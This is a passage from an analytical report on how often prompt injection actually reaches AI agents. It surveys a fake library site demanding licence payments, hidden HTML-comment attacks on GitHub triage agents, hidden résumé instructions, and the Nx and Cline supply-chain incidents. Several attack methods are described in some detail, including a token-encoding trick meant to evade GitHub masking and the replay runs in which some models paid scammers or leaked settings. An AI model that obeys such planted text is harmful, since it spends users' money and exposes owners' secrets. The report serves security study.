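That account is part of the most convincing attempt to make money from agents. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026, describes a website posing as documentation for a Python library. The attackers filled the site with search keywords so that an agent looking for help with the library would find it.

Once there, the agent reads that it needs a $3 licence to fix an error. This demand appears in text positioned outside the visible page, and again in a block of structured data that search engines use to interpret websites. The agent can pay by card through Stripe or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a cryptocurrency payment, the page produces a fake licence key, so the agent may treat the error as fixed. Related sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market reports,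 according to SC Media.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, then tried it on the site with 26 models. Four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the easiest model to attack in the Gray Swan contest. The test used no real money. Zscaler gave the agent no spending limit and told it to operate independently, so the result applies best to agents whose users have removed the usual checks. The result is still more worrying than the compliance rates for summaries, because the text came from a live website and four models took the action the attackers wanted.

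Zscaler also found that the cryptocurrency wallet named on the page had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site requested. The company suggests that the wallet's owner may have used it in earlier attacks, so these payments are not evidence that an agent fell for the scam. Even a payment of the right amount wouldn't prove that an agent had made it, because the site showed human visitors the same payment options and a developer could have paid by hand. There could still be victims who don't appear in the wallet's records, since card payments through Stripe would never reach it.

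Other accounts overstate this evidence. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incidents and hazards monitor, includes an AI-generated summary that says Zscaler documented campaigns "resulting in financial losses". Zscaler's report documents no such losses. By the stages of evidence set out earlier, the attack was planted and worked in a test, but nobody has shown that an agent in ordinary use followed its instructions.

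A second campaign that Zscaler found was less successful in testing. The attackers copied DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and hid text for AI systems that described the copy as the official site. None of the 26 models tested accepted the fake when they could also see the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it had only other web pages for comparison, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake page was the only source. Zscaler counts these as two failures in 26, but they occurred under different conditions.

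All three companies sell protection against such attacks. Unit 42 lists four of its parent company's products before its analysis, and the Forcepoint and Zscaler posts both end by describing how their products detect the pages. The companies also publish the pages' addresses, so other researchers can check that the pages exist. Their commercial interest matters more in their choice of examples and words. Zscaler, for instance, calls the results of its sandbox test "measurable real-world impact". Google has a different interest, since it sells AI agents and wants customers to trust them. Its post ends by describing its security work.

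### What web scans miss

A scan of the public web, such as one using Common Crawl, misses instructions that attackers email to employees, as in EchoLeak. It also misses those planted in shared documents and calendar entries that agents read from private accounts. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the risk to assistants that draw on many such sources at once.

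Tests suggest that email deserves attention. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* reports a Forcepoint laboratory experiment from August 2026 in which hidden text took over an email summariser. The summariser had no safeguards, so the experiment shows what can happen to a badly protected system. It doesn't measure how many criminals send such emails.

Most social media is missing as well, including most of Facebook, LinkedIn and X, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login and sites that disallow crawlers. Google says it has seen prompt injections on social media and is leaving them for a separate study. This gap is important because anyone can post on social media, while the web scans mainly found text that site owners had put on their own pages. Researchers have separately studied GitHub issues and job applications, where strangers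 can also submit text that an agent will read.

A website that recognises AI agents by the way they request pages can also send them a malicious version of a page and send everyone else, including Common Crawl's collector, a harmless one. The advertising scam that Unit 42 found used a script to assemble part of its text in the visitor's browser after a delay. A scanner will miss that text if it doesn't run the script or stops too early, and Common Crawl's copies are mostly of static pages.

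Unfamiliar wording may be the most serious limitation, because it affects even the pages the scans covered. Khodayari and colleagues, Google and Forcepoint all began with lists of known phrases, so their scans could miss instructions in other languages, in images, or in wording not on their lists. For this reason, Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound and say that how much text went unseen is an open question.

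The phrase lists also affect what the scans seem to show about attackers. Khodayari and colleagues searched largely for phrases that tell a model to abandon its task, so they were bound to find mostly those. They report that 99% of their instances give this instruction directly, and suggest that defenders concentrate on this pattern. But the fake licence in Zscaler's first campaign presents the payment as a routine step in fixing an error, and an attacker can write such a page without any of the usual phrases. Forged data, which succeeded far more often than ordinary instructions in the tests on GPT-5.2, may contain no command to search for. The scans are therefore best at finding the crude attacks that developers have trained their models to resist, and the low compliance rates may not hold for the attacks the scans missed.

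## How many attacks reach agents that read GitHub issues and job applications?

Researchers found about one hidden attack on an AI agent in every 3.3 million items in public GitHub discussions. About one résumé in a hundred contains hidden text meant to influence screening software, but most of this text lists keywords and gives no instructions. Neither finding shows that an attack succeeded against an agent in ordinary use.

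### Writing for a known reader

Someone who publishes a web page usually can't tell whether an agent will ever read it. On GitHub and in hiring, outsiders know or suspect that the organisation they send text to will pass it to an agent. Besides agents that review pull requests, many software projects run agents that sort new issues (bug reports and requests). Anyone with an account can open an issue, which often starts the agent automatically. An attacker can also look up the agent's tools in the project's public workflow files before writing the issue.

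Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes how the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University used prompt injection to steal keys from three commercial agents. They put their instructions in titles, issues and comments on GitHub. The stolen keys also came back through GitHub, so they didn't need their own server.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) points out that job applicants also write the document they are judged on. Applicants who attempt an attack usually know less about their target than attackers on GitHub, since they can't see which software an employer uses. They also have to expect that a person will open the file, so they hide the injected text, for example by making it white on a white page.

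### 43 attacks in 142.7 million items

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) of the security company Radware looked for HTML comments (notes in the source text that agents receive but GitHub never displays) in about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. They collected every public issue and pull request opened from June to September 2026, about 95 million in all, and took the rest from a partial archive that goes back to August 2025.

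About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, but most of it was notes to human editors or marks left by software tools. Automated filtering and a manual review left 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents, or about 16 per million items examined. The researchers call this comparable to the rate on the open web.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
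| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | 178 | One agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steer what an agent writes | 374 | 156 | Write code reviews in Japanese |
| Restrict or expose agents | 345 | 96 | Leave the section meant for a person alone |
| Attack | 43 | 32 | Send the project's access token to an outside address |

Nakibly and Babo count a text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against its owner's interests. Of the 43 attacks, 19 were meant to steal secrets such as access tokens, 16 to make the agent do an unrelated task, and eight to forge its verdict on an issue or pull request.

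Many attackers chose their targets carefully. In 24 attacks, they addressed a particular kind of agent that the project ran, usually one that sorts new issues. Nineteen attacks targeted projects belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine attacks, the attackers named the agent's own tools or output fields, so they must have read the project's configuration.

The most elaborate attack was in a July 2026 issue on Google's Gemini CLI project. To a person, it looked like an ordinary bug report about API keys. Hidden text told the project's duplicate-detection agent to run a command that would encode the project's access token and copy it into a variable with a harmless name. If a later step in the workflow printed that variable, the token would become public, and the encoding would keep GitHub from automatically masking it.

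Other attacks had much smaller aims. One account filed 11 of the 16 side-job issues on a single day, all in its own projects. Any agent that worked on them was supposed to give the account's other projects a star, GitHub's equivalent of a "like". In another case, a user of a small game bot asked for a new command that would also secretly award that user a million points.

Project front pages, known as READMEs, contained almost no attacks. Among the two million most popular projects, the researchers found two attack texts, each of which appeared twice. One was an instruction for visiting language models to buy a digital token. The researchers found none in another 250,000 READMEs from newly created projects. This makes sense because maintainers write these pages, and most have no reason to attack their own users.

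### No clear rise in attacks

The data are complete from June to September, so those months can be compared fairly. The fourth column leaves out the 11 issues filed by one account, and the last column combines the three other kinds of hidden text.

| Month in 2026 | New issues and pull requests | Attacks | Without the 11 issues | Other text for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 18.9 million | 15 | 4 | 118 |
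| July | 22.0 million | 5 | 5 | 197 |
| August | 24.8 million | 8 | 8 | 356 |
| September | 29.4 million | 4 | 4 | 448 |

The number of attacks shows no clear trend, but it is so small that even a doubling would be hard to detect. Text written for agents that wasn't an attack nearly quadrupled, mainly because more projects now use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents.

That growth could help attackers later. Anyone who can comment on an issue can type the same markers that a project's agents use, and 47 of the markers in the study record an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo found no attack that copied a project's real markers. They didn't examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who wrote them, so the study doesn't show how many projects would accept a forged marker.

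The overall rate of one in 3.3 million is a poor estimate of the risk to a project that runs an agent. Wiz's *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)* puts the number of public workflows with AI agents in the thousands, so most GitHub issues probably never reach one. Gemini CLI, the most frequently attacked project in the study, had its first known attack in March 2026. Three more arrived among roughly the next 7,300 items, judging by GitHub's item numbers. That is about one in 2,400, more than a thousand times the overall rate, though few projects are attacked that often.

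### Why automated counts mislead

Before the manual review, a language model had labelled 1,019 items as attacks. The reviewers confirmed only 32 of them. They rejected 830 altogether and found that another 101 were instructions from projects to their own agents, often in the same commanding tone as an attack. The other 11 genuine attacks were among items that the model had labelled as steering what an agent writes. The model's count was therefore about 24 times the 43 confirmed attacks, even though it had put a quarter of those in the wrong category.

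The model received only each item's title and hidden text. A reviewer also needs to know who wrote an instruction and whose agent it addresses to tell whether it is an attack. For example, an instruction telling a project's agent to skip a check would be an attack from a stranger but not from a maintainer.

Copied text caused a second large error. Many projects provide a form for new issues or pull requests, and GitHub copies the form's hidden guidance into every item. Of the 13,141 items that the model had kept as relevant, 7,890 contained only such text. If the researchers had not checked the items against the forms, they would have attributed text written by the projects to thousands of contributors.

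Searching for known phrases worked even worse. In a trial on one month of GitHub data, 116 of 123 matches were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection or testing defences against it. Security companies that publish detection figures without manually reviewing the matches could have similar error rates.

The study misses any attacks that the software discarded before manual review, and it leaves out attacks in visible text, such as the titles that Guan's team used. A second reviewer independently labelled 243 items, including all 43 attacks, and the two sides settled their disagreements by discussion. The paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

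### Criminals or researchers?

Some of the 43 attacks may be the work of security researchers. Six of them send data to services that record incoming web requests, which researchers often use to prove that an attack ran. Several of the targeted projects belong to companies that pay for reports of security flaws. The accounts also look established. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted, and only two were less than a month old.

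None of this is conclusive, since a thief can use the same recording services and an old account. Microsoft has also seen injection attempts hidden in HTML comments in public projects. It believes one actor was using a copy of a well-known documentation project to test which attack texts work. An actor might do this before reporting a flaw or exploiting it.

Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 harmless tests that were labeled as tests. They kept any attack that could have received real secrets, even if it was labeled a test. Leaving out the six attacks that use recording services would reduce the total from 43 to 37, and adding the 11 excluded tests would raise it to 54. Their rule makes sense for a maintainer, who loses control of a stolen token whatever the thief's motives. But 43 may be too high as a measure of criminal interest.

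Better evidence would have to come from what happened afterwards, which the text of the issue doesn't show. A researcher would normally report the flaw to the company, while a thief would use the token.

On November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still readable with their hidden text intact. Seven of the eight deleted items were issues that the account seeking stars had filed in its own projects, and only one targeted project had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place. An agent that sorts new issues typically reads each one when it arrives, so the old attacks mainly endanger coding agents that search past discussions.

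### Would the attacks have worked?

The researchers gave all 43 items to five current models, each acting as the kind of agent the attacker had targeted. The models could ask to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment. The tools were mock versions, so the researchers recorded the requests without carrying them out.

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed the attacker's instructions in eight attacks, one of them only in part. Four were among the eight attempts to forge a verdict, and four were among the 19 attempts to steal secrets. In one theft attempt, Luna called the attacker's address and printed some of the settings stored on its machine. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 followed none of the attacks. Luna's result deserves more weight than the other four because a project that runs an agent on every new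 issue has good reason to choose a small, cheap model.

The resistant models sometimes returned no answer, Opus on 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet on 16. This blocked the attack but also left the legitimate task undone, so an outsider might be able to stop an agent from processing an issue.

Each model gave only one response per item, so the replay may have missed attacks that succeed only occasionally. The researchers scored multi-step attacks only on their first step, and they wrote their own instructions for the agents instead of using the projects' real ones. The mock tools also lacked the credentials and permission limits of a live project. Isbarov and colleagues kept both by running real GitHub workflows.

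Removing the HTML comments stopped all compliance, but the study's design made this almost inevitable. The sample contained only attacks in HTML comments, and the researchers counted an action as compliance only if the same model didn't take it once the comments were removed. The result confirms that the hidden text caused the harmful actions, but it doesn't show how well a filter would work against attacks in visible text. A filter would also remove hidden text that projects use legitimately, unless it chose what to remove based on who wrote it.

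The replay shows only what these attacks could do. In the study's one case of a real agent following a hidden line on GitHub, the project itself had written the line to ask agents to name their tool and model.

### Hidden text in 1% of résumés

Job applications contain far more hidden text. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,682 résumés held by hireEZ, a recruitment platform. Its detector flagged 2,030, about 1%. The detector first looked for text too small or too faint for a person to see, then asked GPT-5 whether the text seemed intended to manipulate screening software.

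The team calls this rate a lower bound, but it includes false alarms. To check the detector, they ran a second one on 62,029 of the résumés and reviewed samples by hand. The first detector had flagged 793 of the 62,029, of which an estimated 683 were genuine, and had missed 41 genuine cases that the second one caught. Correcting for these known errors would lower the count by about 9%. The reviewers also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small could easily contain none even if both detectors had missed it in 1% of résumés.

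More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained hidden lists of skills, extra work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University article about the study, therefore wrongly describes the whole 1% as hidden instructions. The study's percentages imply that about 140 résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions.

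Applicants were also hiding keywords in résumés before language models were used to screen them. Between 2019 and 2023, the detector flagged 0.6% to 0.8% of résumés in the larger of the study's two collections. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they didn't test either explanation. In the smaller collection, the estimated number of flagged résumés kept growing because the number of applications grew faster than the rate fell.

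Other estimates vary widely. The Independent reports that the hiring platform Greenhouse puts the figure at 1% of applications. According to Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*, the staffing company ManpowerGroup detects hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans. Fortune (2025) reports a Greenhouse survey in which 41% of American job seekers admitted to using prompt injections or hidden text. The survey doesn't strictly contradict the lower rates, because one person can send many applications and use the trick in only a few. But inspecting the documents gives better evidence of how many contain hidden text.

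### Does it improve an applicant's chances?

Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions and chose not to test hidden text on working systems, so their study can't show whether the trick works, but laboratory tests suggest that it can. In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026), Baxi, Xu and colleagues asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job. When all ten were equally qualified, adding an instruction to one résumé moved it up by an average of 4.1 places with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.4 with the older GPT-4o-mini. When qualifications varied, a weaker applicant who added the instruction gained 6.5 places with DeepSeek.

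The advantage shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek it almost disappeared once about 80% of them did. At the rates found in real résumés, most groups of ten applicants would include at most one who used the trick, which is when it helped most.

These experiments didn't test the hidden keywords that most real cases use. *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (Mu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested them along with three other kinds of attack on models that sorted applicants into three grades. Some of the attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. Real hiring systems often add other filters and a human review. Recruiters interviewed by Built In doubt that the tricks influence the software or the people using it.

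Applicants who hide instructions in their résumés also risk getting caught. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter who changed a résumé's font to black and found an instruction for ChatGPT to praise the candidate.

### Why applicants cheat more often than thieves attack

Comparing 1% of résumés with one in 3.3 million GitHub items exaggerates the difference. Counting only résumés that contain instructions lowers the résumé rate to about one in 1,400. The most attacked GitHub project had a rate of about one in 2,400 items. That project is an extreme case, but its rate suggests that much of the gap comes from the millions of GitHub items that no agent reads.

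Motive probably explains much of the rest. Nearly everyone who sends a résumé wants a favourable verdict, but few people who report a bug want the project's access token. The applicant is already sending the document and only has to add one line, which can be copied from social media. If the trick works, the applicant benefits immediately, whereas someone who steals a token still has to find a use for it.

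The skills required are different too. An applicant can add keywords without knowing anything about the employer's software, which Zhang and colleagues suspect is one reason keywords are more popular than instructions. A thief on GitHub has to find a project whose agent holds something worth stealing, then write instructions that the agent will follow. The thief also risks prosecution, while an applicant risks losing a job offer.

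Petty manipulation is also rare on GitHub, so low stakes can't be the whole explanation. Contributors could hide text to get the AI reviewer to accept their code, but only four of the 43 attacks were in pull requests, and only one of those tried to forge a verdict. Contributors often have a public reputation to protect, and anyone who reads the source text can find what they hid. Job applicants are strangers to most employers and can try again elsewhere.

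If this account is right, manipulation should be most common where many people submit documents and benefit directly from a favorable decision. Academic publishing is one such setting, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 case in which authors used prompt injection to influence the review of their papers.

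## Which attacks on agents have had real victims?

The best-documented victims are users of Nx, a set of tools for building software. In August 2025, malware in tampered Nx packages published secrets belonging to more than 1,700 of them and used AI agents on the victims' machines to look for more. There is much less evidence of victims from attacks that plant instructions in text an agent reads. An attacker probably used this method in early 2026 to steal the publishing token that the coding-tool maker Cline used to release new software versions, but Cline's report doesn't prove that its agent followed the planted instructions. In three other well-known cases, investigators found malicious add-ons for agents in circulation but didn't identify anyone who had lost data or money.

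Three of the affected companies published their own accounts. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) covers an attack on the company's coding agent. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity* describes the Nx theft, and Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes the attack on Cline. The count of Nx victims comes from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, because Wiz collected much of the leaked data. The security company Koi investigated a fake tool for the email service Postmark, and The Hacker News (2026) reports on Koi's audit of add-ons for OpenClaw.

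| Date and target | Route | What the attacker did | Did an agent obey? | Confirmed victims | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Amazon Q users | Tampered official release | Tried to make the agent delete files and cloud resources | No, the code failed to run | No users | AWS |
| August 2025, Nx users | Tampered packages | Published secrets and private code | Yes, on some machines | Over 1,700 users | Wiz |
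| September 2025, Postmark users | Fake package | Copied outgoing emails | No need, the tool made the copies | None counted | Koi (estimate only) |
| Early 2026, OpenClaw users | Malicious add-ons | Spread password-stealing malware | Unknown | None counted | The Hacker News |
| February 2026, Cline and its users | Probably text in a GitHub issue, then a tampered package | Installed OpenClaw without permission | Probably, but unproven | Cline itself; number of users unknown | Rizwan |

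Other cases may exist, especially from after the spring of 2026.

### How the Nx theft worked

The attacker put commands in the title of a pull request to the Nx project on GitHub. An automated check inserted each title into a command without cleaning it first, so the attacker's commands ran with the project's own permissions. This step needed no AI agent. The commands obtained a key with write access, added a malicious script in a separate branch, and started the project's publishing process on that branch. The script stole the publishing token, and the attacker deleted the branch and the records of the run.

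The attacker used the token to release malicious versions of several Nx packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code. Strumpflohner says these versions stayed on npm for four hours. When someone installed one, a script automatically collected tokens and other secrets, then posted them in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account.

The script also checked for the command-line agents Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started the agent with options meant to skip the usual approval requests and prompted it to list files that might contain secrets. The malware was already running on the machine, so the attacker didn't have to hide this instruction in a document or compete with a request from the user.

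Even with these advantages, the agents added little to the theft. About half of the victims had none of the three installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Wiz links some of these refusals to a version in which the attacker described the search as a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system. Default limits on which folders Gemini could read stopped almost a quarter of its searches. In many other cases, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files.

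Wiz examined data from more than a thousand of the affected users and found that the AI search had published files from 225 of them. About half of the victims had an agent, so the search returned something for somewhat under half of those who did. Ordinary code exposed most of the secrets, since the roughly 20,000 files from the AI search contained fewer than 100 distinct working ones, while the theft as a whole exposed more than 2,000.

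In a second wave, an attacker used the leaked tokens to enter at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of which belonged to organisations, and made more than 6,700 private repositories public. These accounts overlap with the original victims, so the two counts can't be added. In a third wave, an attacker used two users' compromised accounts to publish over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation. Wiz had seen no successful theft of cryptocurrency when it wrote its report, so the confirmed losses are secrets and private code.

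### Cline: from an issue to a tampered release

In December 2025, Cline set up Claude to sort new issues on its GitHub project. Claude could run commands on the machine that processed the issues, so any GitHub user could try to trick it into running code by putting instructions in an issue's title.

That machine had no permission to change Cline's source code, but it shared a cache of saved files with the process that built Cline's nightly releases. Rizwan explains that commands run by Claude could fill the cache until GitHub deleted the legitimate files, then put altered files in their place. The release process would later load the altered files and run the attacker's code, which could read the publishing tokens.

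Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on January 1, 2026. Cline didn't act until Khan made the weakness public on February 9, then removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes. While replacing its tokens, the company deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The management page staff used to check their work showed no active tokens.

On February 17, someone used the exposed token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate software agent. Cline replaced the tampered version about eight hours later. Particle.news' *Cline CLI npm Token Compromise Pushed Tainted Release That Installed OpenClaw* reports roughly 4,000 downloads.

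Rizwan credits Khan with finding signs of compromise in the nightly release process, which an attack through the cache would leave. Prompt injection is therefore the most likely explanation for the stolen token, but it isn't proven, because Rizwan doesn't identify a malicious issue or show a log in which Claude follows one. Nakibly and Babo's count of attacks on GitHub can't confirm this either, because the count leaves out instructions in titles.

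The harm to users was minor. Rizwan reports that the attacker took no user data and changed the package only by adding an installation step and a new version number. Cline has an interest in a reassuring account, but anyone with copies of both versions can compare them. The attacker could have used the same installation step to deliver a password stealer, as happened with Nx.

### Downloads, installations and losses

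Reports on package attacks often give the number of people who could have been affected, which can be far higher than the number who were. In one extreme case, an attacker used a GitHub token with excessive permissions to add code to the VS Code extension for the Amazon Q agent. The code was meant to start the agent and have it wipe the user's machine and cloud resources (JFrog, *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code*, 2025). *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code* (Johnivan, 2025) repeats speculation that this could have endangered a million developers. According to AWS, the code reached users in version 1.84.0 but couldn't run because of a syntax error. The attack therefore has no known victims among users, though the attacker did compromise Amazon's release process.

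Nx also had far more installations than known victims. Strumpflohner says it is normally installed about 6 million times a week, or about 143,000 times every four hours on average. Many of those installations would have been of older, safe versions, and automated build systems often install the same package repeatedly. The 1,700 confirmed victims are the users whose secrets appeared in public. Wiz thinks others may have run the malware without it uploading anything.

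There is no such count for the Postmark case. The attacker copied the code of Postmark's official MCP server, a program that lets an agent use an outside service, and published it on npm under the same name. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent the attacker a blind copy of every outgoing email. An agent using the server would send the email its user had requested and see no sign that the attacker had received a copy.

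Postmark confirms the impersonation and the hidden copying but doesn't say how many people had emails copied. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week and guessed that 20% were in active use, or about 300 organisations. It then assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* reports only about 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared from npm.

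Twenty percent of that total is about 330, close to Koi's figure, but both calculations count every download as a separate organisation. Someone who updated through several versions would be counted several times, and security scanners download packages too. Users who never installed version 1.0.16 or later lost nothing. The real number of victims could be from a handful to a few hundred.

OpenClaw's add-ons, called skills, show the same problem on a larger scale. Koi examined 2,857 skills on the ClawHub marketplace and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Of these, 335 told users to install a fake prerequisite that was really a password stealer for Apple computers. Other counts differ widely:

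- *ASTELD* (2026) cites a larger scan by the security company Bitdefender, which found at least 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, or about 8%. Unit 42 cites an earlier Bitdefender figure of about 17%.
- *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184 malicious skills from just 12 accounts, one of which published 677.
- *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a study of 98,380 skills from public registries that confirmed 157 as malicious by their behaviour, or 0.16%.

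The studies covered different periods and marketplaces, and probably used different standards of proof. All of them count listed skills, which is weak evidence of how many people installed one. Download counts don't help either, because the attackers inflated them to move their skills up the rankings.

It is also unclear how often OpenClaw agents followed a malicious skill's instructions. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examines a fake Yahoo Finance skill whose only purpose was to make the agent pass installation instructions to its user, who would then run the malware. *ASTELD* describes such campaigns as a new class of attack because the skills can work through plain-language instructions. *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analysed 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, concludes that most were ordinary supply-chain attacks adapted to a new kind of package. Koi's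 results favour the second view, since nearly all the skills it flagged relied on the old trick of a fake prerequisite.

A later case may have gone further. *SKILLLITE* cites a June 2026 summary from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, which describes a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw" that tricked developers and AI agents into running malicious installation steps. This wording implies that some of them ran the steps, but it doesn't include a number.

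### Langflow and Marimo: fast attacks on decoys

Two cases from 2026 show how quickly attackers can exploit ordinary software flaws.

Langflow is a program for building agents. On March 17, its developers disclosed a flaw, CVE-2026-33017, that let anyone run code on an exposed Langflow server with a single request and no password. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the first attempt to exploit it came about 20 hours later, before anyone had published a working example. The attackers had apparently worked out the method from the developers' advisory.

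All the attacks Sysdig observed hit its own honeypots, and they came from six internet addresses over 48 hours. Four of these addresses sent the same test command within about 35 minutes and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so there may have been only two operators. The attackers took passwords and keys from the honeypots, but Sysdig's report names no real organisation that lost anything. The report's subtitle, with its claim that attackers "compromised Langflow AI pipelines in 20 hours", gives a stronger impression than this evidence supports.

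Marimo is a notebook program that data scientists use to write and run Python code. It isn't an agent, so attacks on it are only indirect evidence about agents. A flaw disclosed on April 8 let anyone who connected to an exposed copy open a command line without logging in. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) records the first exploitation 9 hours and 41 minutes after disclosure. One attacker took fake credentials from a honeypot, a decoy system, in under three minutes. Another 125 IP addresses scanned the honeypots without exploiting the flaw.

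Activity soon increased. *CVE-2026-39987 update* (Clark, 2026) describes 662 exploit events between April 11 and 14 from 11 or 12 addresses (the report gives both numbers). One operator produced 195 of them, so the total is a poor guide to the number of attackers. Some attackers used the fake credentials to enter decoy databases, and one installed malware that could control the machine remotely.

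According to GCVE (2026), a database of software flaws, CISA added the Marimo flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on April 23. The listing doesn't prove there was a real victim, because CISA also accepts successful attacks on honeypots as evidence of exploitation. Sysdig set up its honeypots only after each advisory appeared, so someone could have attacked a real server before the first recorded attempt.

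### Does the gap depend on the route?

These cases suggest that the gap between a known weakness and its exploitation is short for ordinary flaws, already closed for some package attacks, and still wide for attacks that use text hidden in content. The evidence for each claim has different limits.

For ordinary flaws, attackers had a working attack less than a day after a description was published. This is good evidence that first attempts come quickly, but Sysdig could observe only its own decoys, so it could not tell how many real systems the attackers entered.

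Malicious packages have hit many unrelated victims, most clearly in the Nx theft. But about half of the Nx victims had none of the agents that the malware tried to use, and they lost their secrets anyway. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes a 2026 campaign in which a group called TeamPCP moved through hundreds of organisations and reached GitHub's internal repositories. The group stole developers' credentials through poisoned packages, a method that works whether or not the victim uses an agent. For packages made for agents, such as OpenClaw skills, it is clear how widely attackers have planted malicious ones, but not how many victims there have been.

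Hidden text has the least evidence of real victims. Cline is probably a victim, but it is a single organisation, and the studies of websites, GitHub and résumés described earlier didn't confirm any victims. This makes sense because only this route depends on the model's compliance, and the Nx malware often couldn't get the model to comply even when it started the agent itself.

The routes can also combine. If text did give the Cline attacker access to the publishing token, one successful injection led to a package that people downloaded about 4,000 times. Hidden text could therefore contribute to mass exploitation even if it hijacks only one agent, provided that agent can publish software. Investigators would probably record the victims under the package attack.

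### Why some victims may be missing

The Nx theft has a reliable count largely because the attacker posted the stolen data in public repositories with distinctive names. Even so, when Wiz contacted more than 50 major organisations, the vast majority said this was the first sign of the theft they had received. Nx had already posted warnings in the repositories, but the repositories were often in users' own accounts, outside the view of their employers' security teams.

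Victims are much harder to count when the attacker keeps the stolen data private. In the Postmark case, the copied emails went to a server the attacker controlled, so users would have to search their own email logs for the hidden recipient to learn whether they were affected. Koi notes that deleting the package from npm didn't remove it from machines that already had it. The package may have kept copying some users' emails without their knowledge.

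Stolen credentials can also cause harm long after the theft. Almost 90% of the GitHub tokens leaked in the Nx attack still worked more than 24 hours after GitHub had removed the first repositories. GitHub later cancelled most of them, but over 40% of the leaked npm tokens remained valid when Wiz published its findings. An organisation broken into months later with one of these tokens may see only a valid login and never connect it to Nx.

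Instructions hidden in content may leave the least evidence. A malicious package usually remains on the victim's disk, and an attack on a software flaw often produces unusual network requests. But an agent that follows instructions in an email uses permissions its user gave it, so the logs may show only that it opened a file or sent a message. In an attack like EchoLeak, the only visible trace could be an image that failed to load. Unless the operator saved the model's input, investigators may never find the cause. Cline's agent ran on a temporary machine, so any record the workflow didn't save elsewhere would have been lost when the machine was deleted.

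Some victims also keep quiet. According to the security blog mbgsec, practitioners share stories of attacks on AI systems in private forums, though outsiders can't check them. The blog also says that most organisations aren't looking for such attacks, and the Nx victims' surprise supports this.

None of this justifies assuming thousands of hidden victims. Security companies have a reason to look for victims, because finding one brings publicity. Scans for planted text also don't depend on victims noticing or reporting anything. If attackers were routinely using public pages to control agents, the scans should have found more attempts at theft, unless the attackers used wording the scans didn't recognize. Attacks with many unseen victims are most plausible in private email and shared documents, which the scans didn't cover.

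## Why do most criminals still target people rather than agents?

Proofpoint speculates that criminals have little reason to change their methods because deceiving people still pays. This is probably part of the answer, but criminals can target both people and agents by hiding instructions for an agent in the same email they send to deceive a person. Tools for writing such instructions cost from about $150 a month, which a couple of profitable hijacks would cover. If criminals mostly haven't bothered, hijacks probably succeed less often, or earn less money, than the demonstrations suggest.

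### What $150 a month buys

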